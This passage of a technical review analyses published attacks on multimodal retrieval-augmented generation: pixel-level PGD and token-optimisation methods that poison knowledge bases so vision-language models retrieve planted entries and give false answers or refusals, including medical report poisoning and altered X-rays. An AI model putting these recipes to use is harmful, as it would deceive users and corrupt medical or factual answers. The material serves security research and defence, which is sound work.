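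| Weights (retrieval, generation) | Move of the two pixels | Change in retrieval loss | Change in generation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | (−1, +1) | −2 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 1 | (+1, +1) | 0 | −3.5 |

Both losses fall in the first row. In the second, the generation loss falls a lot and the retrieval loss does not change. The update to the first pixel changes direction when the ratio of the weights passes 1.5, the ratio of the two gradients at that pixel.

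A real page has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and the two gradients will agree in sign at many of them. If we idealise the weighted gradients as independent, normally distributed random numbers of the same typical size, one joint step lowers each loss by $1/\sqrt2$, or 71%, of what a step spent on that loss alone would achieve. If the weighted retrieval gradient is twice as large, the joint step achieves 89% of the separate step's reduction for retrieval and 45% for generation. Two unrelated aims therefore interfere with each other fairly little at first. They interfere seriously when the gradients oppose each other at most pixels, or when the pixels reach the edge of the budget.

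The effect of each weight also depends on the scale of its loss. A cosine can change by at most 2, while the cross-entropy of a long answer can start at several dozen. ColPali's MaxSim sums one match score per question token, so its gradient can be many times larger than that of a single cosine unless the attacker rescales it. A retrieval weight of 2 could therefore have little effect against CLIP but a strong one against ColPali.

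As the target tokens approach probability 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy generation loss shrinks towards zero, so this loss has little further effect on the pixels. The retrieval loss, however, continues to move the image towards the question in embedding space even when the image already outscores every legitimate page.

### The attack step by step

Shereen and colleagues call their method multi-objective PGD. It runs as follows:

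1. Take a page image that isn't relevant to any of the questions. They repeated each attack from five different starting pages.
2. Draw a batch of eight questions from the attacker's set.
3. Run the retriever on the image and the questions, and compute the retrieval loss with weight 2.
4. Give the generator each question together with the image and, if $k>1$, the random pages. Compute the generation loss with weight 1.
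5. Carry the gradients of both losses back to the pixels and add them.
6. Take one PGD step with the summed gradient, within the budget of 8/255. The step size falls in a straight line from 0.003 to 0.0003.
7. Repeat from step 2 until 250 steps are complete.

The attacker's set has 80 questions, so 250 batches of eight use each question 25 times. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches the edge of the budget after about 11 steps. The remaining steps revise directions, mostly for values that the two losses or different questions push in opposite directions. The preprint gave 500 steps, so its numbers and those in the final version come from different set-ups.

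The attack requires holding both models in memory, and all the experiments together took about 325 hours on an H100 graphics processor. Towards the end, the optimisation uses steps of 0.0003, or about 0.08 of one colour level, which are too fine for an ordinary image file because saving rounds each value to a whole level. Shereen and colleagues leave open how well the images survive JPEG compression or watermarking before they enter a knowledge base.

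### The white-box experiments

The main collection, a ViDoRe set about artificial intelligence, has 100 questions, each with one relevant page. The company reports have 52 questions, with an average of 2.5 relevant pages per question. The universal attack used 80% of the questions to compute the image and the other 20% to test it, which left only about ten test questions for the company reports.

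Shereen and colleagues combined three retrievers (CLIP, ColPali and GME) with three generators (InternVL3-2B, Qwen2.5-VL-3B and SmolVLM). All six models are small, with at most about 4 billion parameters. The researchers expect larger models to be just as vulnerable, because models from 256 million to 4 billion parameters gave very similar results, but they didn't have the computing power to check.

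Besides the universal attack, they ran three targeted ones:

- *One question.* The image should produce one false answer, which GPT-4o wrote, to one question.
- *Five related questions.* The attacker picks a question and its four nearest neighbours by meaning, and wants the same reply to all five. This stands for an attack on a topic, such as an election or a product.
- *Two questions with different answers.* The questions are unrelated, and the single image should produce a different false answer to each.

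They scored each answer by embedding it and the attacker's answer with a text model and measuring their similarity, where 1 means the same text. The table gives averages over the five starting pages, with the malicious image forced into the context on its own.

| Retriever | Generator | One question | Two questions, two answers | Five related questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | InternVL3-2B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
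| CLIP | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| CLIP | SmolVLM | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ColPali | InternVL3-2B | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.02 | 0.44 |
| ColPali | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| ColPali | SmolVLM | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| GME | InternVL3-2B | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| GME | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GME | SmolVLM | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

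These scores have to be compared with a baseline, which differs between the columns. In the universal attack, an ordinary answer has nothing in common with a refusal and scores about zero. The baseline also seems to be about zero in the five-question attack. It is higher in the one-question attack, because a false answer to a particular question shares its subject and much of its wording with the true one. Images computed for entirely different models scored 0.46 on average in that attack, so an unaffected generator probably scores about the same. The 0.55 for ColPali with InternVL3-2B is barely above that, so it does not mean that the attack succeeded about half the time.

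The universal attack controls the generator almost completely. In eight of the nine pairs, the average similarity to the correct answer was 0.06 or less, whereas without the perturbation it would have been about 0.54. The generators had some ability to answer even from an irrelevant page, and the attack removed it. On the company reports, the same eight pairs scored 0.97 or more for similarity to the refusal, and the ninth, ColPali with InternVL3-2B, scored 0.68. All these results are for questions not used to compute the image. Against ColPali and GME, this attack failed at the retrieval step.

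Retrieval succeeded much more often in the targeted attacks. The next table shows how often the image reached the top five, with the range over the three generators:

| Retriever | One question | Two questions, two answers | Five related questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100% | 100% | 80–92% |
| ColPali | 80–100% | 70–80% | 56–72% |
| GME | 100% | 60–70% | 56–68% |

The percentages are based on very few trials. The one-question attack has five attempts per pair, one for each starting page, so ColPali's top-one rate of 60% with SmolVLM means three successes out of five, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The two-question attack has ten attempts per pair and the five-question attack has 25. The direction of the difference between CLIP and the other two retrievers is clear enough, but small differences between neighbouring cells mean little.

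### Where the two aims compete

The clearest evidence that the retrieval and generation objectives conflict comes from keeping the generator fixed and changing the retriever. With five related questions, SmolVLM's answers scored 1.00 when the attacker also had to fool CLIP, 0.93 with GME and 0.29 with ColPali. All three attacks used the same generator, budget and form of generation loss, so the difference must come from how the retrieval loss changed the pixels.

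ColPali ranked that image in the top five in 56% of attempts and first in 20%. The attack achieved moderate retrieval but poor generation. This imbalance was greater on the company reports. In the one-question attack there, ColPali ranked the image first in every run with every generator, but the answers had an average similarity of only 0.40 to 0.46 to the target.

The universal attack on ColPali had the opposite result. SmolVLM's score was 0.87, but the image reached the top five for only 6% of questions. One possible reason is that the universal attack only has to make the generator refuse every question, while the five-question attack has to make it refuse five and answer the others correctly. Minimising the generation loss in the five-question attack therefore requires finer control over the pixels, while the retrieval loss is already using much of the budget.

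The larger scale of MaxSim might also explain part of the result. If so, a smaller retrieval weight for ColPali would restore the answers but worsen the ranking somewhat. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because the same weights left generation almost intact in the universal attack. Running the five-question attack with several weights and plotting retrieval against generation would show how much better weights could reduce the conflict between the two.

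Some pairs of models show no conflict between retrieval and generation. Against GME, the one-question attack reached the top five in every run and scored between 0.97 and 1.00 for the answer.

Results also vary widely between starting pages, which the averages don't show. For ColPali and SmolVLM with five questions, the best of the five images scored 0.97, so the other four must have averaged about 0.12. The best run matters more than the average to an attacker with white-box access, who can try several pages on a private copy of the models and add only the best one to the knowledge base. The preprint used only one starting page. In its universal attack on ColPali, SmolVLM gave the exact refusal for only 5% of test questions, whereas the final version reports an average similarity of 0.87. The number of steps also changed, but the starting page probably explains part of the difference.

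The five-question attack also changed answers to unrelated questions. With the image in its context, InternVL3-2B, the generator paired with GME, answered these questions with a similarity of 0.57 to the attacker's reply, compared with about zero before the attack. The loss term meant to prevent this had failed. Users would not have noticed, because the retriever never returned the image for those questions. In the one-question attack, answers to other questions stayed almost unchanged.

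Shereen and colleagues also report results for SmolVLM in the complete system with $k=1$, where the image could affect the answer only if it ranked first in the search. In a one-question attack on GME, the score was 1.00 with the image forced into the context and 0.56 without forcing. Three complete successes and two failures in five runs would give almost exactly 0.56. With ColPali, the score fell from 0.77 to −0.11 without forcing, and no run succeeded. These runs seem to have used a different target answer from the main table, since their failures scored near zero rather than near 0.46.

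One entry in the same set of results is probably an error. It gives 0.98 for the universal attack on ColPali with $k=1$ without forcing, but in the main results ColPali never ranked the image first. If the benign page is the only context, nothing would lead SmolVLM to write the refusal. The 0% retrieval rate is the safer figure to rely on.

### Joint optimisation in text systems

Shereen and colleagues optimised both losses together from the start and didn't compare this with optimising them one after the other. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for text. It builds on greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which uses gradients to propose token replacements, tries a set of them and keeps the version with the lowest loss.

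Adding two gradients is much harder for text than for images. The retriever and the generator have different vocabularies and split the same sentence into different tokens, so their gradients have different shapes. To solve this, Wang and colleagues first learn a mapping between the two models' token embeddings and use it to express each retriever token as a combination of generator tokens. Then they spread the retriever's gradient over the individual characters of the text and average it over the characters in each generator token. This gives the two gradients the same shape, so they can be added.

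Their weights change during the attack. For a poisoned text $d_p$, a question $q$ and the best honest text $d_0$, they compute

$$P=\frac{\mathrm{sim}(d_p,q)-\mathrm{sim}(d_0,q)}{D_{\text{avg}}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{1+e^{P}},$$

where $D_{\text{avg}}$ is the average gap in score between neighbours in the top $k$. Retrieval gets the weight $\alpha$ and generation $1-\alpha$. If the poisoned text scores 0.80, the best honest text 0.74 and the average gap is 0.03, then $P=2$ and $\alpha$ is 0.12, so nearly all the effort goes into the answer. If the poisoned text is behind by the same margin, $\alpha$ is 0.88. The generation loss counts only while the text is in the top $k$, because outside it the generator would never see the text.

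This rule could also be applied to images. It would supply the stopping point that the retrieval loss lacks, and it would remove the difference in scale between cosine and MaxSim, because $P$ measures the lead in units of the retriever's score gaps. It might improve results such as ColPali's poor answer scores, but this would need to be tested experimentally.

Wang and colleagues tested Joint-GCG on three question sets, with two retrievers and two generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They report an average gain of 5% over earlier methods and a maximum of 25%, the latter against GCG aimed at the generator alone. The improvement is smaller against LIAR, which alternates between optimising the retriever's part of the text and the generator's part. Across the twelve combinations, the share of questions that produced the attacker's answer was on average 3.7 percentage points higher with Joint-GCG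 than with LIAR, with differences ranging from 0 to 9 points. The largest difference was on Natural Questions with the retriever Contriever and the generator Qwen2, where GCG reached 70%, LIAR 86% and Joint-GCG 95%.

The gain was small partly because LIAR already succeeded for 84% to 98% of questions. LIAR also had to split its 32 adversarial tokens evenly between the two models, while every token in the joint attack could serve both. Joint optimisation could help an image attack more, because every pixel affects both models, and changing the image for the generator after optimising it for retrieval can lower its ranking again.

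Aligning the gradients contributed little. Without it, success fell by about one point on average across six combinations, and in one of them it did not fall at all. Wang and colleagues report an average drop of 2%. Leaving out the retrieval loss lowered success by 3.3 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from optimising for both aims rather than from combining their gradients precisely.

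Text attackers also start with an advantage, because a plainly written false text produced the attacker's answer for 27% to 60% of questions before any optimisation. A pixel change of eight levels can't add a readable false sentence to a page, so the image attack depends entirely on gradient-based optimisation.

### What the attacker has to know about the knowledge base

Wang and colleagues let the attacker see which texts the system retrieves for the question, on the grounds that many RAG systems show their sources. They then removed this knowledge and had GPT-4o-mini write substitute texts to optimise against. The share of questions on the MS MARCO set that got the attacker's answer fell sharply:

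| Retriever | Generator | Plain false text | Optimised against substitutes | Optimised against the real texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | Llama3-8B | 51% | 62% | 94% |
| Contriever | Qwen2-7B | 49% | 58% | 96% |
| BGE | Llama3-8B | 31% | 41% | 87% |
| BGE | Qwen2-7B | 27% | 37% | 92% |

Only about 15% to 26% of the gain from optimisation remained. An attack that controls the answer even when several benign texts are present evidently depends a lot on the attacker knowing those texts.

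Shereen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows 10% of the pages in the knowledge base. For $k=1$ this matters less than it sounds, because neither loss then includes a legitimate page. They also assume that the attacker knows the questions, which is a stronger assumption, especially in the one-question attack, where the attacker computes the image for the exact wording that the user will later type.

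For $k=5$, the calculation does use the 10%, but this imitates the real context badly. If the attacker's 100 pages are a random sample of the main collection's 1,000, they have a 10% chance of including the correct page for a given question, and four random draws then have a 4% chance of picking it. The correct page is therefore in the simulated context about 0.4% of the time. In the real system, ColPali retrieved it in the top five for 98% of questions. The image is thus optimised to prevail over irrelevant pages but then used alongside the page that contradicts it. This may be one reason why attacks computed for $k=5$ worked well only with CLIP, whose top five often lacks the correct page. An attacker who could look up the pages normally retrieved for the chosen question would do better to put those into $\mathcal{I}_{k-1}$ than random ones.

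## Poisoned entries that combine an image with text

In the joint attack on page images, the attacker has to make a generator write particular words by changing pixels. If the knowledge base stores pictures with captions, the caption can simply state the false claim, and a language model can write it in one call. The attacker still has to get the entry into the top $k$. How hard that is depends on which part of the entry the search compares with the question. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, write the score of an entry with picture $I$ and text $t$ as

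$$\mathrm{score}(q,I,t)=\alpha\,\langle E(q),E(I)\rangle+(1-\alpha)\,\langle E(q),E(t)\rangle,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

Only the picture affects the rank when $\alpha=1$, and only the caption does when $\alpha=0$. At $\alpha=1$, the attacker can therefore write any claim in the caption without changing the rank. At values in between, a high score for one part can make up for a low score for the other. Suppose the best genuine entry scores 0.30 for its picture and 0.70 for its caption, while a poisoned entry scores 0.22 for an unaltered picture and 0.85 for a caption that nearly repeats the question. At $\alpha=0.5$, the poisoned entry ranks higher, with 0.535 against 0.50. At $\alpha=0.9$, it ranks lower, with 0.283 against 0.34, and the attacker has to change pixels to raise the picture's score to about 0.29.

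Even then, the image perturbation has to achieve less than in visual document RAG. It only has to get the entry retrieved, so the attacker needs gradients from the retriever alone and doesn't have to split the perturbation budget between a retrieval loss and a generation loss. *MM-PoisonRAG* (Ha, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) used 50 optimization steps for such an image, while Shereen and colleagues used 250 steps through both the retriever and the generator.

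### A false entry for one question

Ha's team attacked a system with three stages. First, CLIP retrieves entries by comparing the text question with the stored pictures and ignoring their captions, so $\alpha$ is 1. A reranker, which is a vision-language model, then sorts these entries by the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether each one is relevant. The generator receives the top-ranked entries.

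Ha and colleagues took questions from two public sets, MultimodalQA and WebQA, and kept only those that both of their generators, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, got wrong without retrieval. This left 125 questions from MultimodalQA and 1,261 from WebQA. The generator received one entry per question on MultimodalQA and two on WebQA. Each knowledge base contained only the entries that belong to its questions, so the one for MultimodalQA can hold at most a few hundred images, which makes it easier for a poisoned entry to rank high.

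Their local attack is a targeted attack with one poisoned entry per question. In its simpler version, the attacker has no access to any of the three models. GPT-4 invents a wrong answer and a caption that supports it, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws a matching picture. For a question about the colour of a dress that was really black, the entry might show and describe a white one. In the stronger version, the attacker has CLIP's weights and also adjusts the picture's pixels to raise its cosine similarity with the question. With LLaVA as reranker and generator, the results were:

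| Picture | What the reranker considers | MultimodalQA: poisoned entry in context | MultimodalQA: attacker's answer | WebQA: poisoned entry in context | WebQA: attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | No reranker | 36.0% | 22.4% | 58.1% | 19.4% |
| Generated | Picture | 43.2% | 36.8% | 60.4% | 19.6% |
| Generated | Picture and caption | 55.2% | 40.0% | 68.3% | 20.2% |
| Generated, pixels optimised | No reranker | 88.8% | 56.8% | 99.8% | 23.0% |
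| Generated, pixels optimised | Picture | 60.8% | 47.2% | 90.4% | 22.2% |
| Generated, pixels optimised | Picture and caption | 74.4% | 48.8% | 95.9% | 22.8% |

The headline figure of 56% comes from the 56.8% result, which is end-to-end because the retriever had to find the poisoned entry by itself. With Qwen-VL-Chat, the attack without any access reached 46.4%.

The reranker helps the simple attack and hinders the optimised one. Without a reranker, the poisoned picture has to rank first in the search. With one, it only has to reach the top five and then be rated relevant by a vision-language model, and a picture of the right subject with a matching caption does this well. The optimised attack's pixel changes work against CLIP but have little effect on the reranker, which sometimes puts the genuine entry back in first place.

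Some of these successes would have happened without the attack. In a control test on MultimodalQA, Ha and colleagues attached the false captions to blank pictures. The retriever never returned these entries, but the attacker's answer still appeared for 4.8% to 8.8% of questions. The attack's real effect is therefore several percentage points smaller than the figures in the table.

In another control, which attached the false caption to the genuine picture, the poisoned entry reached the generator for 28% to 43% of questions, but the attacker's answer appeared for only 4.8% to 7.2%, no more than in the test with blank pictures. In this system, the false claim seems to have worked mainly through the generated picture. This is surprising because one might expect the picture to get the entry retrieved and the text to produce the false answer.

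On WebQA, optimising the pixels raised the share of questions with the poisoned entry in context from 58% to nearly 100%, but the share given the attacker's answer rose only from 19.4% to 23.0%. If the generator treats the entry the same way in both tests, these figures imply that about 14% of its answers would be scored as the attacker's even without the entry. Retrieving the entry would then add about nine points, or about two with Qwen-VL-Chat. A high background rate is plausible because the scoring for WebQA counts overlapping key words, not exact answers.

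Ha and colleagues explain the weak result differently. The generator receives two entries for WebQA, so a genuine entry may correct the poisoned one. This correction can explain only a small part of the result. After the optimised attack without a reranker, the system retrieved 10.9% of the genuine entries. Each question has at most two, so a genuine entry was present for at most 22% of questions.

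### One entry for every question

The global attack of Ha and colleagues is universal and also has two versions. In the version with access only to the retriever, the attacker starts from random noise and moves the image towards the average embedding of all the questions for 500 steps, which is the same idea as an adversarial hub. The attacker adds five such entries, each captioned as relevant to any question to get past the reranker.

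With the weights of all three models, the attacker adds a single entry and maximises a weighted sum over the questions $q_i$:

$$\lambda_1\sum_i\cos\big(E(I'),E(q_i)\big)+\lambda_2\sum_i\log P_{\text{reranker}}(\text{Yes}\mid q_i,I')+(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\sum_i\log P_{\text{generator}}(\text{refusal}\mid q_i,I').$$

The first term gets the picture retrieved, the second keeps it in the results after reranking, and the third makes the generator output an apology instead of an answer. The caption, which is part of both models' input, stays fixed. In most set-ups, the three weights were between 0.2 and 0.5, and the optimisation took 1,000 to 3,000 steps. Here the pixels have to determine the answer again, so there is no longer a saving in optimisation.

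This version produced the reported fall to 0% accuracy on WebQA, from only 22.7% before the attack, with Qwen-VL-Chat in both roles and a reranker that considers captions. On MultimodalQA, accuracy with Qwen-VL-Chat fell from 56.0% to 1.6% in the main tests, and to 0.8% with some other choices of the three weights. With LLaVA in both roles and a reranker that considers only pictures, accuracy fell less, from 51.2% to 23.2%.

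Ha and colleagues conclude that access to the retriever is enough for maximum damage. Their results support this for LLaVA on MultimodalQA, where the five entries lowered accuracy to 8.8% in every set-up. They don't support it for WebQA. With LLaVA and no reranker, the results there were:

| | Genuine entries retrieved | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| Five entries, retriever access | 0.0% | 13.4% |
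| One entry, access to all models | 44.9% | 0.4% |

The five entries displaced all the genuine evidence but left half of the correct answers intact, whereas the single entry displaced only about a quarter of the evidence and left almost no correct answers. On this set, controlling what the generator writes lowered accuracy far more than removing its evidence did.

The single entry also had little effect when Ha and colleagues used LLaVA as the reranker and Qwen-VL-Chat as the generator. Accuracy on MultimodalQA fell only from 49.6% to 47.2%, or from 51.2% to 46.4% with captions, although the attacker had the weights of both models. They attribute this to the models' different embedding spaces, which make the optimisation harder. They also gave the generator's answer a weight of only 0.02 in the optimisation, compared with 0.9 for the reranker and 0.08 for retrieval, which may have contributed.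 The five simpler entries still lowered accuracy to 8.8% in the same system.

These conditions favour a universal attack because the attacker optimises the picture for the same questions that later test it, whereas Shereen and colleagues tested their universal images on held-out questions. The picture also begins as noise, so anyone browsing the collection could notice it, while the local attack's pictures look like ordinary illustrations.

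### False captions under genuine pictures

An attacker often can't replace a picture but can edit the text beside it. Edemacu and Shokri give product listings and news archives as examples, where the operator controls the pictures but sellers or staff write the descriptions. Their attack, called MM-MEPA, leaves the picture unchanged and works as follows:

1. A language model (GPT-4.1-mini) receives the picture and the target question and writes many captions, all containing the attacker's claim.
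2. The attacker embeds every caption and discards those whose similarity with the picture is below a threshold $\tau$.
3. Among the remaining captions, the attacker keeps the one most similar to the question.

In symbols, the chosen caption is

$$t^*=\underset{t_j:\;\langle E(I),E(t_j)\rangle\ge\tau}{\arg\max}\;\langle E(q),E(t_j)\rangle.$$

Suppose an attacker has three captions that score 0.82, 0.78 and 0.70 against the question and 0.18, 0.26 and 0.31 against the picture. To avoid filters that compare a caption with its picture, the attacker sets a threshold of $\tau=0.25$ on the picture score. This rules out the first caption, so the attacker uses the second, which scores higher against the question than the third.

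The attack needs no gradients. Edemacu and Shokri assume the attacker has no knowledge of the retriever or the generator, but steps 2 and 3 require a text encoder and an image encoder. If the attacker's encoders rank captions differently from the target's, the attacker may not choose the best caption.

They tested four retrievers and two generators, with one false caption for each of 230 MultimodalQA questions and 2,511 WebQA questions. A success means that the generator's final answer appears word for word in the false caption. The retrieval column covers both generators, since they share the same search results:

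| Question set | Retriever | Genuine entry retrieved before the attack | Poisoned entry retrieved | Success with BLIP-2 | Success with LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA ($k=1$) | CLIP | 96.5% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 40.1% |
| | FLAVA | 69.1% | 38.3% | 48.0% | 36.6% |
| | OpenCLIP | 97.8% | 43.5% | 53.0% | 40.1% |
| | SigLIP | 15.2% | 86.5% | 91.6% | 73.3% |
| WebQA ($k=2$) | CLIP | 66.1% | 89.1% | 64.5% | 52.4% |
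| | FLAVA | 68.4% | 89.1% | 63.9% | 51.6% |
| | OpenCLIP | 78.5% | 94.1% | 66.7% | 54.7% |
| | SigLIP | 15.7% | 11.4% | 25.4% | 24.2% |

The paper's headline success rate of more than 91% comes from attacking the SigLIP retriever on MultimodalQA. Before the attack, SigLIP found the right entry for only 15% of questions, and few operators would deploy a retriever that performs so poorly. With the other retrievers, the attack's success rate on MultimodalQA was between 37% and 53%.

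In several rows, the success rate is higher than the retrieval rate, which shouldn't be possible if the caption causes the answer. This may be partly because the two rates have different denominators. The success rates on MultimodalQA all match whole numbers out of 202 questions, while the retrieval rates match whole numbers out of 230. But even with these denominators, there are 101 successes and only 93 retrievals with CLIP and BLIP-2. At least eight answers must have matched the caption without the generator seeing it, probably because a caption contains many words and a short answer can match one by chance.

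The loss of correct answers is a safer measure because chance matches don't affect it. On MultimodalQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 27 percentage points. On WebQA, it fell by about 30 points with every retriever except SigLIP. With CLIP and LLaVA, for example, it fell from 38.3% to 7.9%. A genuine picture was still among the two retrieved entries for 53% of those questions, so retrieving one gave little protection.

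This conflicts with the control test of Ha and colleagues, where a false caption under a genuine picture had no effect on the answers. The retriever in that test ignored captions, but that can't fully explain the result, because the entry still reached the generator for up to 43% of questions. The two systems may present captions to the generator differently. Edemacu and Shokri state that the generator receives the retrieved captions together with the pictures, and a generator that relies on the caption will repeat the caption's content. Operators have to test their actual pipeline to know the risk from edited captions.

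### When the user's question contains a picture

If a user uploads a photograph, the search can compare it directly with the stored photographs. In such a search, an entry's text does not affect its rank, so the attacker can put any claim in it. But the attacker loses the advantage of the modality gap, as in the test with bird photographs. According to Ha and colleagues, *PoisonedEye* (2025) and *Spa-VLM* (2025) attack systems of this kind.

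Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, cite *Poisoned-MRAG* (2025), since renamed MRAG-Corrupter, among the work showing that targeted false entries can reach the generator and determine its answer. They object that most such attacks rely on knowing users' questions in advance, which their own attack, M³Att, does not need. M³Att targets systems in which a doctor submits an X-ray or a tissue image and receives similar cases with their reports.

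Getting a poisoned entry retrieved is difficult with medical images. Chest X-rays look alike and their embeddings lie close together, so any query has many genuine neighbours. Yang and colleagues exploit this similarity to approximate future queries. The attacker samples images from the same source as the knowledge base and groups their embeddings into 40 clusters. For each cluster, the average of the 50 embeddings nearest its centre stands in for future queries. The attacker then picks a real medical image whose embedding is already near this average and moves it closer with 500 steps of PGD, within a budget of 16/255. One image per cluster gives 40 poisoned entries, less than 1% of the knowledge base.

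The attacker can do this with the retriever's weights or by estimating the gradient from its outputs alone:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\sigma u_m)-\mathcal{L}(x-\sigma u_m)}{2\sigma}\,u_m.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the similarity with the cluster's target. The attacker measures it twice, once with a small random pattern $u_m$, scaled by $\sigma$, added to the image and once with the same pattern subtracted. If adding the pattern gives a higher similarity than subtracting it, the estimate points along the pattern. Averaging over many patterns gives a usable direction. Yang and colleagues report that retrieval success was comparable with and without access to the weights. This version is black-box in that the weights stay hidden, but the attacker must be able to submit images to the target system's embedding model and measure the results many times.

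They found that crude errors in the text fail, because current models have enough medical knowledge to reject or correct them. They therefore had GPT-5 rewrite the genuine reports with changes that a doctor might find debatable. A rewritten report may change the severity of a finding, replace the diagnosis with one that looks similar and is about as common, or make the recommended follow-up more or less urgent.

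Yang and colleagues tested five generators, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, and report an average loss of 8.78% in performance. The average hides large differences between tasks. The next table gives results for GPT-5 with one retrieved entry, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect:

| Condition | Yes/no questions on chest X-rays (IU-XRay) | Classifying tissue images (CRC100k) |
|---|---|---|
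| No retrieval | 88.3% | 45.4% |
| Retrieval, no attack (average over retrievers) | 93.9% | 92.0% |
| Attack, CLIP retriever | 92.0% | 77.4% |
| Attack, BGE-VL retriever | 93.5% | 68.6% |
| Only queries that retrieved a poisoned entry | 87.4% | 0.0% |

On the X-ray questions, a poisoned report mostly just cancelled the benefit of retrieval. GPT-5 could answer most of these questions without retrieval, and evidently continued to do so. On the tissue images, it depended on the retrieved case, and its performance fell to chance when that case was poisoned. A medical RAG system is thus most vulnerable on the tasks where it most needs retrieval.

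The tissue results also allow a rough estimate of how often poisoned entries reached the generator. If performance is zero when a poisoned entry is retrieved and 92.0% when a genuine one is, the totals imply that poisoned entries were retrieved for about one query in six with CLIP and one in four with BGE-VL. The GPT-4o results give nearly the same rates. These rates are considerable for an attacker who knows none of the queries and adds less than 1% of the entries.

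This attack needs both the altered image and the false report. When Yang and colleagues left the images unaltered, or kept the altered images but restored the genuine reports, performance recovered for all five generators.

### Short texts that a photograph retrieves

An attacker may need only text, even when the user's query is an image. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) splits a malicious text into two parts. One part contains the instruction or false claim, and the other is a short string of tokens that serves only to get the text retrieved.

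They find this string by sampling, which avoids the problem that gradients don't lead directly to words. The attacker starts with equal probabilities for every token at each of, say, ten positions and draws thousands of random strings. A call to the embedding model scores each one by the cosine between the complete text and the query. The attacker keeps the best fifth of the strings and updates the probability of token $v$ at position $i$:

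$$p_i^{\text{new}}(v)=(1-\beta)\,p_i(v)+\beta\,\hat p_i(v),$$

where $\hat p_i(v)$ is the token's share at that position among the best strings and $\beta$ is 0.55. A token with probability 0.10 that appears in 40% of the best strings rises to 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.265. After 30 rounds, the sampling concentrates on strings that score well. This takes up to 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost $0.21 per question with a commercial model from OpenAI.

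The procedure does not require a text query. Chang and colleagues also ran it with MS COCO photographs as queries and OpenCLIP as the embedding model, and report near-perfect retrieval with only a few optimised tokens. This result deserves less weight than their main tests on 11 text collections because they present it as an illustration and it covers only retrieval. It is still plausible, since the modality gap should help the attacker here as it did with pictures.

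In their tests on text, attaching one optimised string to other malicious texts raised each text's similarity with the question, from around −0.1 to as much as 0.76. An attacker could therefore change the claim without optimising a new string. The retriever never returned their malicious instruction for ordinary questions when the instruction had no such string attached. The unoptimised entries of Ha and colleagues were retrieved, probably because each one was about the subject of its question.

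### Comparing the attacks

The success rates of these attacks measure different things. Ha and colleagues count how often the attacker's answer appears, or how far accuracy falls. Edemacu and Shokri count answers that occur anywhere in a caption, which is easier to satisfy. Yang and colleagues report an average loss over several tasks, and Chang and colleagues' test with photographs as queries measured retrieval only. The numbers of entries are also hard to compare, because "one per question" means 125 false entries for an attacker who targets all 125 MultimodalQA questions, while the 40 medical entries have to work for every query. The two rows for local attacks can be compared directly with each other, as can the two for global attacks, but across the other rows a higher percentage doesn't mean a stronger attack.

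| Attack | What the attacker alters | Access required | Entries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ha and colleagues, local | New picture and caption | None | 1 per question | Attacker's answer: 22–46% on MultimodalQA, 15–20% on WebQA |
| Local, optimised | The same, plus pixel changes | Retriever weights | 1 per question | Attacker's answer: 38–57% on MultimodalQA, 19–23% on WebQA |
| Global | Picture made from noise, caption | Retriever weights, all questions | 5 in total | Accuracy falls to 9% on MultimodalQA, 13–15% on WebQA |
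| Global, joint | Picture made from noise, caption | Weights of all three models, all questions | 1 in total | Main tests, same model as reranker and generator: accuracy falls to 2–23% on MultimodalQA, 0–0.6% on WebQA. Different models: 46–47% and 6–11% |
| Edemacu and Shokri | Caption only | Any text and image encoders | 1 per question | Answer occurs in false caption: 37–92% on MultimodalQA, 24–67% on WebQA |
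| Yang and colleagues | Pixels and report | Retriever weights or outputs, sample of similar images | 40 in total | Average performance loss of 8.78% |
| Chang and colleagues, image queries | Text only | Outputs of the embedding model | 1 per query | Near-perfect retrieval |

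## Perturbing the image in the user's question

An attacker who can't add anything to the knowledge base may still be able to alter the image a user submits. The altered image can mislead both the retriever and the generator, even though every stored entry is genuine.

The attacker can make the system retrieve only what the collection already holds, so they can get a particular false answer only if a genuine entry supports it. This condition is easy to meet in medicine, because any useful collection of reports includes reports of illness. For example, an attacker could alter a healthy person's X-ray so that the system retrieves another patient's accurate report of pneumonia.

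### Who could alter the picture

*Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker with a financial motive who submits an altered X-ray to a hospital's system to get a false diagnosis, then uses it as evidence of malpractice or to support an insurance claim. The attacker is the user and needs no access beyond the ordinary upload form.

The user can also be the victim. An attacker could publish an altered photograph that other people later submit to the system, without knowing what they will ask about it. An attacker who controls an app that sends pictures to the system can read the user's question before changing the picture.

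### How HV-Attack moves the search off the subject

Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *HV-Attack*, attacked systems that take a photograph with a text question, such as a picture of a sport and a question about its history. The retriever embeds the picture $I$ and the question $T$ separately and adds the results:

$$E(q)=E_I(I)+E_T(T).$$

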